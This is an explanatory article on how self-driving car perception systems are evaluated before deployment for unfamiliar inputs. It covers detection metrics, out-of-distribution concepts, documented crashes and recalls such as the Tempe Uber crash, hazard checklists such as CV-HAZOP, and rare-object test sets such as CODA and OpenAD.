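# Testing self-driving perception for novel inputs before deployment

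## What a perception system does and when it can be tested

A self-driving car's perception system consists of the sensors and software that detect objects, estimate their positions and speeds, and identify drivable space. Current cars do most of this with neural networks, which learn from examples. People collect driving data and label the cars and pedestrians in it, and a training program adjusts the network until its output matches the labels. This works well on roads that resemble the examples, but the network can fail badly when it encounters something they did not contain, such as a mattress in the lane or a lorry lying on its side. Manufacturers want to find such errors before anyone rides in the car, and looking for them before deployment is called pre-hoc assessment. Understanding what this assessment can and cannot find requires knowing what the software computes and how engineers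 normally evaluate it.

### From sensor data to a driving plan

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public driving dataset recorded with two small electric cars in Boston and Singapore. Each car carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar, a spinning laser scanner that measures distances. The lidar turned twenty times a second. Each camera took its picture when the lidar's beam crossed the middle of the camera's field of view, so the picture and the laser points show nearly the same instant. The pictures are 1600 by 900 pixels. One full turn of the lidar, called a sweep, gives at most about 70,000 points, accurate to about two centimetres, at distances of up to 70 metres. To lay the points over the picture, software needs the exact position of every sensor on the car and has to correct for the distance the car travelled during the sweep.

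The system then runs two operations on the data, detection and segmentation. Detection puts a box around each object, in three dimensions if lidar is available, and gives the box a class such as "car". Segmentation gives every pixel a class without separating individual objects, and software can use it to mark out the drivable road surface. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, distinguishes both from plain classification, which gives one label to a whole image or object.

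Sensor fusion combines data from the sensors, either by merging their separate lists of objects or by feeding all the data into one network. This is useful because the sensors are good at different things. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo credits lidar with precise geometry, cameras with reading signs and traffic-light colours, and radar with measuring speed and working through rain, fog or dust.

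Tracking links the boxes in successive frames, so that a pedestrian detected in both this frame and the last is treated as one person with a direction and a speed. Data from earlier sweeps improves velocity estimates even before tracking. When Caesar and colleagues gave a lidar detector ten sweeps (half a second) instead of one, its average velocity error fell from 1.21 to 0.30 metres per second. They also scored trackers on the longest gap in a track, since losing a pedestrian for several seconds is harder for a car to handle than many short interruptions.

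The tracked objects and the drivable space go to a prediction module, which forecasts where the objects will be over the next several seconds. A planning module then chooses a path, and a control layer converts it into steering, throttle and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this classical chain. If perception misses an object, every later module misses it too, unless a separate check catches it.

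Some makers have replaced the separate modules with an end-to-end model, in which training adjusts everything between the sensors and the driving commands at once, with good driving as the goal. Nebot and Berrio Perez date this change to version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, in which a single network replaced the whole chain from camera to actuation. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that many end-to-end systems still compute objects or occupied space on the way to a plan, but training shapes these intermediate outputs for planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model of this mixed kind, trained end to end but with explicit objects and road elements among its outputs so that other software can check them. Testers can compare a list of objects with what was on the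 road, but if a network maps pixels straight to steering, they can only judge the driving, and a car that passes a pedestrian at a safe distance may or may not have detected one.

### How a detector learns and how testers score it

During training, the detector proposes boxes on each labelled image. A formula called the loss measures how far these are from the boxes that people drew, and the training program changes the network's weights to reduce the loss. Any region without a drawn box counts as background. The detector also gives each proposed box a confidence between 0 and 1, and engineers discard boxes below some threshold. For example, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used 0.20 for stop signs in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. A low threshold gives more false detections (reported objects that are not there), and a high one gives more missed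 detections (objects that are there but go unreported). A network can be wrong with high confidence, so confidence is not a dependable probability of being right.

To score a detector, testers run it on labelled images that they kept out of training. They first have to decide when a predicted box *A* counts as having found a labelled box *B*. The usual measure is the overlap of the two, called intersection over union:

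IoU(*A*, *B*) = area(*A* ∩ *B*) / area(*A* ∪ *B*)

Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the prediction is 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A common convention sets the threshold at 0.5 for pedestrians and 0.7 for cars, so this prediction would be accepted for a pedestrian but not for a car. Caesar and colleagues replaced IoU with the distance between box centres on the ground, because a slight offset reduces the overlap to zero for something as small as a bicycle.

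Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Say the test images contain five pedestrians and the detector outputs six boxes. Sorted by confidence, they give this count:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
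| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.30 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would keep four boxes, for a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. Average precision (AP) does not depend on a choice of threshold because it is the area under the precision-recall curve. Here each newly found pedestrian adds 0.2 of recall at the precision reached in that row, so AP = 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) ≈ 0.68. The fifth pedestrian adds nothing because the detector never finds it. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. The nuScenes version also averages over four matching distances, from 0.5 to 4 metres.

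### What the average leaves out

Two detectors in the nuScenes tests came out almost level: PointPillars, which uses only lidar, at 30.5% mAP, and MonoDIS, which uses only camera images, at 30.4%. Class by class they were nothing alike. PointPillars reached 68.4% on cars and 1.1% on bicycles, while MonoDIS had 47.8% and 24.5%. Nobody could guess from the 30.5 that the lidar detector was close to useless for cyclists. Conditions disappear into the mean in the same way. Night scenes made up 11.6% of the dataset, and on them mAP was 36% lower for PointPillars, in relative terms, than on the full validation set, and 55% and 58% lower for two camera-based detectors. (Night scenes contain few objects and are hard to label, so some of that drop may come from the data.)

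A breakdown by class or by hour would repair these gaps, but it can't show how a detector handles objects that the test doesn't score or doesn't contain. Caesar and colleagues' annotators labelled 23 kinds of object, and the detection benchmark scores ten of them. It leaves out animals, debris, wheelchairs, pushchairs and ambulances, mostly because there were too few examples, so a detector that misses every wheelchair in the test set loses no points for it. These omissions are visible in the documentation, but an object that appears nowhere in the test images leaves no trace. Test images normally come from the same collection as the training images, so whatever is absent from one tends to be absent from the other.

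### What counts as unfamiliar

The training distribution is the mix of scenes and labels that the training examples come from, including how often each occurs. For nuScenes, this is busy streets in two cities, mostly by day. An input unlike those examples is out-of-distribution (OOD), and it can differ from them in more than one way.

Under covariate shift, the input looks different but the correct label stays the same, as with a pedestrian in fog. Formally, the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) differs from training, while the rule that connects inputs to labels, *p*(*y* | *x*), does not. Under semantic novelty, the training labels do not cover what is on the road. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, gives the example of a dog crossing in front of a car whose segmentation network was trained on Cityscapes. That dataset has no class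 for dogs, so the network has no correct answer available. The paper classifies an overturned truck separately, as "semantic shift", because "truck" is one of the labels and only the arrangement is strange. Other papers use "semantic shift" for the dog. Semantic novelty can cover both cases, since neither cleaning up the image nor switching to a backup sensor would, by itself, supply the missing concept. Covariate shift and semantic novelty are independent of each other, as *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) stresses, and a dog in fog is an example of both.

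The manufacturer defines the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. The standards body ASAM gives the example of a motorway system whose ODD is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. Under the University of York's guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, developers should show that the car drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A draft UN regulation, summarised by the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires manufacturers to describe the domain by geography, road type, weather, lighting and other road users.

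Whether an input is inside the ODD is a separate question from whether it resembles the training data. Rain is outside the motorway system's domain even if its training data include plenty of it. A kangaroo on a dry motorway is inside the domain, but *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) uses kangaroos as its example of what is missing from a detector trained on city traffic. A domain description can specify conditions such as fog, but it can hardly list every unexpected object, such as a mattress, that might appear on the road.

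Whether an input counts as "never seen" depends on the labels in the training data as well as the images. The nuScenes recordings contain animals, but a detector trained only on the ten benchmark classes gets no boxes for them, so it learns to treat the dogs in its images as background. It also depends on the network's representation, the internal numbers into which it converts an image, because "similar to the training data" means similar in those numbers. Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks trained on the same dataset may learn different features, so the same picture may be ordinary for one and unusual for the other. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures unfamiliarity with large general-purpose vision models, independently of the network that does the driving. One such tool can serve many cars, but a score computed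 in one model's representation may not track the inputs on which another model fails. Ferreira and colleagues also call the notion of "OODness" ambiguous. Many unfamiliar inputs do no harm and some familiar ones produce errors, so they would judge a checking method by whether it catches wrong outputs.

### Errors, failures and three times to look

A wrong output is an error, and it becomes a failure when it leads to harmful or unsafe behaviour. Labelling a tree as a street lamp doesn't change how the car drives, but missing a pedestrian who is crossing may kill someone.

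The same output can be acceptable or not depending on the road surface. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the distance a car needs to stop comfortably, in metres, as *sr*/3.6 + *s*²/(250*f*), where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. At 48.29 km/h (30 mph) with a one-second reaction time, the distance is 25.84 metres on dry asphalt and 50.72 on wet. A detector that first reports a stop sign at 40 metres is therefore early enough for a comfortable stop on the dry road but too late on the wet one.

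People can look for perception errors before deployment, while the car is driving, or after a crash. Before deployment they have labels and time, and can repeat tests, but they must supply the inputs themselves. On the road the car encounters new inputs without labels, so a runtime monitor, a component that checks perception while the car drives, has to work from the raw sensor data, the network's intermediate values, its final output or some mixture of these. According to Yatbaz and colleagues, the monitor's alarm can hand control back to a human driver or, in a car that does not rely on one, start a manoeuvre that brings the car to a state of minimal risk. Investigators get the most reliable knowledge of errors after a crash, when the harm has already happened. They can reconstruct what was really there and compare it with what the software reported, as they did after an Uber test car killed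 a pedestrian in 2018.

A monitor runs while the car is driving, but engineers can test it beforehand. Ferreira and colleagues survey the methods. The simplest is to inject faults. Testers mix in images from a dataset with other classes, or add noise or fog to good images, then count the alarms the monitor raises and the alarms it should have raised. The results depend heavily on how testers decide when the monitor should raise an alarm. When Ferreira and others scored monitors on whether they caught the perception network's actual errors, most of those built to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs produced many false alarms and many misses.

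A more informative method is to run the same simulated drives with and without the monitor. Suppose ten of 200 drives end in a collision without the monitor and four with it. The six avoided collisions are the safety gain, the remaining four are the residual hazard, and every needless stop in the other drives counts as lost availability. Simulated driving has also exposed safety violations that tests on fixed images had not. Engineers can also run the monitor over recorded drives before release and send the frames that trigger it to a human reviewer.

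All of this requires test inputs, and the main difficulty is finding novel ones. Engineers cannot list every object and scene that will be new to the network. If they could, they could add them to the training set, and the inputs would no longer be novel. The number of possible nuScenes camera frames has more than ten million digits. Nearly all of those frames are meaningless noise, but no one has a procedure for listing the rest. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues regard validating a complete ODD as impossible. Waymo, which has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, concedes that "it's impossible to find every edge case on the road". How much any number of miles can prove is a separate statistical problem.

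No one has a full list of what a perception system will encounter on the road, so every method of testing before deployment uses a substitute for that list. The substitute may be a set of photographs of odd objects that somebody thought to include, a procedure for degrading good images, a program that generates new scenes, a score for unfamiliarity, a set of common-sense rules, or the reasons the system produces for its own outputs. Each covers some of what the system will encounter, but nobody can check how much without the full list.

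## Documented kinds of perception error

Past errors on public roads are a natural source of test cases. Manufacturers in the United States must report safety defects and certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. After one fatal crash, investigators also published what the software had computed from moment to moment. The known cases fall into seven kinds, according to what was wrong with the perception system's output.

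### Seven ways for the output to be wrong

The plainest kind of perception error is a missed detection. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's robotaxis had at least seven low-speed crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers because the software sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects. Nobody was hurt, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. A chain hung across a driveway covers few pixels, reflects few laser pulses and is probably rare in training data.

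False detections are harder to document, because braking for an object that isn't there usually doesn't cause a crash. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 after 354 complaints about Teslas braking without warning or apparent cause. A driver's complaint can't show whether the software reported an object that wasn't there or misjudged a real one. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) mentions Teslas that braked for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. This case is borderline because the software detected a shape that was there, but the sign didn't apply to anyone.

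Misclassifying an object may be harmless, or it may change what the car expects the object to do. Prediction software often relies on the class, since a vehicle will probably follow its lane while a pedestrian may cross it. The main case on record is the Uber crash in Tempe, in which the car's software gave one woman three different wrong labels.

The software can also classify an object correctly but misjudge its position, size or speed. In March 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, said the car had detected both halves of the bus and then lost sight of the front one. It kept estimating the rear half's position from the expected path of the hidden front half, even though the rear half was braking in plain view. Such errors can be hard to separate from errors of prediction.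 In 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled software that could wrongly predict the movement of a car approaching slowly from the side and then stopping (CarComplaintData, 2025). It is unclear from the notice whether the software had measured the other car's speed correctly.

Some errors appear only over time, when the tracker loses an object, changes its label or drops information about it. On 8 May 2026 a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo concluded the software did not retain the officer's command while he was out of sight. A test using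 single photographs of police officers would have missed this error, because the software recognised the signal correctly while the officer was visible.

Sensing degrades when dirt on a lens, glare or smoke removes information from the sensor data. If the software doesn't register the loss, it can mistake a hidden stretch of road for an empty one. On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox car encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it back out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox described the defect as software that in certain situations may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. It recalled all 105 of its cars and released new software on 15 July. The company said the update enhanced an existing ability to detect smoke, so its engineers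 had considered smoke before this incident.

In the remaining kind of error, the system recognises an object but misses that it isn't serving its usual function. In June 2021 a Tesla driver posted a video of his car following a truck on a motorway. The truck was carrying traffic lights, which were switched off and controlled no traffic. The car's display showed one traffic light after another appearing at the back of the truck and flying towards the car. The detector had classified the objects correctly, so its output would have counted as correct on a benchmark that scores boxes and classes.

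Elhafsi and colleagues, who report that such trucks have caused Tesla's Autopilot to disengage, call cases like this semantic anomalies. In their view, no single component fails, but the system lacks reasoning about the whole scene. However, the perception system also seems to have made an ordinary speed error. The display showed lights streaming past the car, so the software must have treated them as stationary objects by the road, when the real lights were moving at motorway speed. The clues to the right reading were all available: the lights were dark, they were moving, there was no junction, and they were on the back of a truck. Each clue is easy to detect, but the system has to be built or trained to connect them.

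### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its own driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber gave the recorded data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, and this account follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

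The software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", and it predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. It generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but it gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as static. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

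| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating several times | static after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
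| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | bicycle | still in the car's path; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | the operator takes the steering wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, and her successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement again, it still assigned her the goal of travelling along the lane, based on that label. Even a correct label might not have led the software to predict that she would cross, because Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalking. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk,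 and might predict a crossing only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

The system did detect her, and for several seconds the car had room to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a stop from 72 km/h takes about 42 metres. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. The software placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, when roughly 22 metres remained and the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum.

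At that point the system delayed braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than the permitted limit, the software waited one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could have caused needless extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system could brake fully only if that would still prevent the collision. Here it would not, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

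The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than perception, as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with that braking active, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 16 km/h in the other three.

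After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only soften a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar scene, because Uber's engineers had studied the crash scene more closely than any other.

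According to the NTSB, Uber's fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. More driving of the same kind might well have missed the fault for a long time. Single test images could have revealed that the detector gave uncertain classifications for a person with a bicycle, but not that changes in the label erased the record of her movement. To find that, a tester would need a sequence several seconds long and would have to check the predicted path as well as the bounding boxes.

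### Perception or decision

Zoox's software failed to detect smoke, whereas Waymo's flood recall, ten weeks earlier, concerned water that the software did detect. On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The software perceived the water at least well enough to slow the car, and the defect was its decision to keep going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

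The software would have passed a test that only checked whether it detected flooded roads in pictures. The test would also have needed to check whether the software could judge if the water was too deep to drive through, and how the car then responded. The word "potentially" suggests that the software was uncertain about the depth, which is itself a perception problem, but the filing gives no depth estimate or confidence value to confirm or rule this out.

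Waymo first responded by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It did not change perception or planning. Waymo then paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

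The school-bus recall of December 2025 looks like another decision error. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars stopped, or began to stop, for buses with flashing red lights, then set off again before the lights went out or the stop arm folded back. The cars had evidently detected the buses, since they responded to them. But the public description doesn't rule out that the software lost track of the lights while the car waited, much as it later lost the officer's command.

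According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo recalled its cars because they could enter freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo said the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the zone. The recall followed 13 events. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April in Phoenix, cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them, which is fairly clearly a perception error. In the other seven, all on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo gave the "and/or" explanation for these seven, which could mean that different cars went wrong for different reasons.

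The Bay Area cars could have detected every cone and still gone wrong. A row of cones across a lane means that the lane is closed, but a planner that receives them as separate small obstacles may look for a gap between them. This would be the same kind of error as in the traffic-light truck case, where the objects were correct but the scene was misread. Waymo has not published the object lists that could confirm this.

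Waymo's new software was meant to address each possibility by recognising construction zones better, giving them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowing the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 6 November, before the last three, Waymo had restricted where its cars could drive to prevent such incidents, according to Tiền Phong. In one of the earlier incidents, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. A day later, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California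 barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway service in its other markets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for hand signals at junctions, each covering its fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished updating the hand-signal software on 6 November. At the end of the month, its only remedy for the closed lanes was still to stay off freeways. The June update had changed both recognition and priorities, so outsiders cannot tell which fell short, or whether more images of cones or a different planner would help.

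### What the public record leaves out

Recalls and crash reports record errors that had consequences or nearly did. They leave out errors that made little difference, such as missing a pedestrian on the far pavement when the car had no need to react, or a false detection that slows the car slightly. Counting recalls by error type would therefore overstate how common missed barriers and closures are, and understate errors that are usually harmless but become dangerous when, for example, the missed pedestrian steps into the road.

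Which errors get documented also depends on who witnesses them. Many of the 2026 cases involved police, firefighters or road workers, who notice when a robotaxi gets in their way and have someone to complain to. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) quotes the top US auto safety official on a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. The pattern is no doubt real, but when a car misjudges a plastic bag on an empty road at night, there are no such witnesses to report it.

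Companies and regulators can disagree about what counts as a defect. Zoox initially argued to NHTSA that two problems in its earlier software were not defects, because the situations were unlikely and the harm would be slight. It had already fixed the software when it filed a recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position" (Zoox, 2025). Waymo's recall over chains and gates likewise came months after the repair. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long worked on the safety of self-driving cars, asks what other incidents ended in a quick fix with neither a recall nor a news story, a question nobody outside the companies can answer.

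Even a recall filing can be incomplete. Waymo's chronology for the flood recall begins with the 20 April incident, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April. The field for describing the cause is blank in the Zoox smoke filing and in Waymo's flood and construction filings. Crash reports tend to describe movements. One that NHTSA collected about a Waymo collision in Los Angeles in January 2026 records the car's lane and direction and that it was slowing for a police officer, with the street names blacked out.

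The Tempe crash shows how much the logs matter. Without them, a car that hit a woman on a lit road at 63 km/h, with almost no braking, would seem to have failed to detect her, and the natural response would be to collect more pictures of pedestrians at night. According to the logs, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but a rule discarded her tracking history. For the 2026 recalls, the public has only the kind of information a bystander would have.

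### Lists of hazards that do not wait for a crash

Researchers have tried to get round this by sorting the situations that could cause trouble, whether or not they have done so yet. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, arrange unusual camera inputs in five levels, from those they consider easiest to detect to the hardest:

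- At the pixel level, the image itself is damaged, by overexposure or dead pixels for example.
- At the domain level, the whole scene looks different although its contents are ordinary, as on a snowy road when the training images show dry ones.
- At the object level, something of an unknown kind appears, such as an animal for which the network has no class.
- At the scene level, familiar objects appear in an unusual place or number, such as a tree lying in the road or a crowd of demonstrators.
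- At the scenario level, the unusual thing only becomes visible over several frames, as when a person suddenly walks into the road.

The domain level corresponds roughly to covariate shift, and the object level to semantic novelty in its narrow sense. The traffic lights on the truck belong to the scene level. The hidden police officer belongs to the scenario level, because he is signaling in some frames and hidden in others. Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) extended the scheme to lidar and radar in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, and split the pixel level into faults in the sensor hardware and physical effects on the measurement.

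These levels classify the input, while the seven kinds of error classify the output, and one kind of input can produce several kinds of error. An animal in the road can lead to a missed detection, a wrong class or a label that flickers between several classes. The corner-case levels also do not cover Uber's rule about tracking history, a software fault that a fairly ordinary input exposed. Testers need the levels to choose what to show the system and the kinds of error to decide what to look for in its output.

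With a five-level taxonomy, testers must still think of the actual situations themselves. CV-HAZOP gives a procedure for generating them. It adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed to find dangers in a plant before building it. The engineers take each pipe or vessel, consider a property such as flow or pressure, and apply a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". For "flow" and "reverse", they ask what would happen if the liquid ran backwards, even if it never has.

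Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) did the same for computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They modelled a camera's view of the world as a flow of information from light sources, through the air, to objects and then to the camera's optics and electronics. They listed the properties of each part and combined them with the guide words. For each combination that made sense, experts wrote down what the deviation would mean physically, how it could mislead an algorithm, and a concrete example. The resulting public checklist has more than 900 hazards.

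Applied to a robotaxi, the procedure leads to tests such as these:

| Part | Property | Guide word | What it means on the road | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | transparency | less | smoke hides part of the street | add smoke of increasing density in front of a pedestrian; note when the detection disappears and whether the system registers poor visibility |
| Object | thickness | less | a chain hangs across a driveway | hang chains of several gauges on a closed course and measure the distance of first detection |
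| Objects | position | other than | a known object is where it has no function | drive behind a truck that carries traffic lights |
| Camera optics | transparency | part of | dirt covers one corner of the lens | mask part of the image while a cyclist passes through it |

Each test also needs a pass mark set in advance and a control, the same scene without the hazard, to show that the hazard caused the error. For the smoke test, a reasonable requirement is that the car either detects the pedestrian or registers that its view is blocked and slows down. Detection alone can't be the requirement, because no camera could find a pedestrian in smoke above some density.

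None of these four tests depends on an accident happening first. An engineer working through the air's transparency in 2015 could have written down the smoke test eleven years before Zoox's recall. It would be unfair to make too much of this, because the matching row is easy to find after a crash. Before the crash, it is one row among 900 others, and the checklist contains no probabilities to set it apart.

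Zendel and colleagues tested whether their hazards make vision harder. They marked where hazards from the list occur in two sets of test images, Middlebury and KITTI, and then ran six stereo-matching algorithms, which compute distance from a pair of cameras. The algorithms did worse at the marked places than on average. Marking the images also shows which hazards a test set lacks. The algorithms were from 2015 and computed distances rather than classes, so a current detector may do worse on different hazards.

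The larger limitation is that hazards combine. Nine hundred hazards make 404,550 pairs, and some situations involve more than two hazards, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night, outside a crosswalk, in front of software that discards earlier observations. A checklist organised around how an image forms would also not point testers to that software problem. It can suggest the smoke, the chain and the dirty lens, but testers still have to find or make the images and choose which of the hundreds of rows to try first.

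## Testing with rare objects and degraded images

A tester who has picked a hazard from a checklist still needs images of it. Testers can search archives of recorded driving for odd objects that nobody labelled, which are mostly useful for testing semantic novelty. To test covariate shift, they can use software to degrade ordinary labelled images with fog, blur or noise.

### Finding rare objects in recorded driving

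In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a test set that many later researchers have used. They counted an object as unseen if it met two conditions. It had to block, or be about to block, a path the car might take, and it had to either fall outside the common classes of driving datasets or be an unusual example of one. They took the common classes from the labels of one large dataset, SODA10M: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle.

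Most of the images came from ONCE, a collection of a million scenes from Chinese cities. The search used no labels and had four steps:

1. Software removed the lidar points on the ground and grouped the rest into clusters, each of which was probably one object.
2. It projected the clusters onto the camera image and drew a box around each.
3. A segmentation network marked buildings, vegetation and other background, and the software dropped boxes that mostly covered these.
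4. A detector trained on millions of ordinary scenes marked the common objects, and the software dropped boxes that overlapped with them.

This left solid objects near the car that the detector had not recognised. About 10% of the scenes still had boxes around such objects, and human reviewers kept 1,057 of these scenes, roughly one in a thousand of the original million. Adding scenes from KITTI and nuScenes brought CODA to 1,500 scenes, with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. Two other annotators checked each annotator's work.

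Li and colleagues then ran existing detectors on these images without further training. In the main comparison, a box on the object counted as a detection regardless of its label. They measured average recall (AR), recall averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Precision would have been misleading because CODA labels only the difficult objects, so a detector would have lost points for correctly finding an ordinary parked car.

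The best result came from RetinaNet, a standard detector, trained on the driving dataset BDD100K:

| Test images | Average recall |
|---|---|
| BDD100K's own validation set | 40.4% |
| CODA, all objects | 12.8% |
| CODA, common classes only | 27.5% |
| CODA, novel classes only | 9.7% |

Recall also fell on classes the detector had learned, so some of the drop comes from unusual examples, different cameras and different countries. The 12.8% understates the share of objects found because it includes higher IoU thresholds, at which loose boxes count as misses. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the detector found 23.2%.

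The test is harsh partly because step 4 removed whatever a good detector could already find, so the ONCE scenes test only objects on which one detector had failed. RetinaNet's recall on those scenes was 10.2%. The test is also harsh because most of CODA's objects are cones and barriers, which a detector treats as background if it was trained without labels for them. If a company labels cones, much of CODA isn't novel for its cars. Testers therefore have to check each object against the labels their detector was trained on.

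For *OpenAD*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) labelled objects of 206 classes in 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets and marked whether each object's class appears in each dataset's training labels. They searched for objects with a model that interprets camera images, because lidar clustering misses things like cables and nails lying on the road. In the nuScenes scenes, every conventional detector trained on nuScenes had a recall of 0.00% for unseen classes, including one that reached 45.4% on seen classes. The best general-purpose 2D detector, YOLO-World v2, which accepts class names as text, reached 10.2% on unseen classes and 18.7% on seen ones.

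The zeros are partly due to the scoring rule. OpenAD requires the right name as well as the right position, so a detector with only ten class names scores zero for a perfect box around a cement block, which CODA would have counted. CODA's rule is closer to what a car needs to avoid a collision, but the name helps the car judge whether the object might move.

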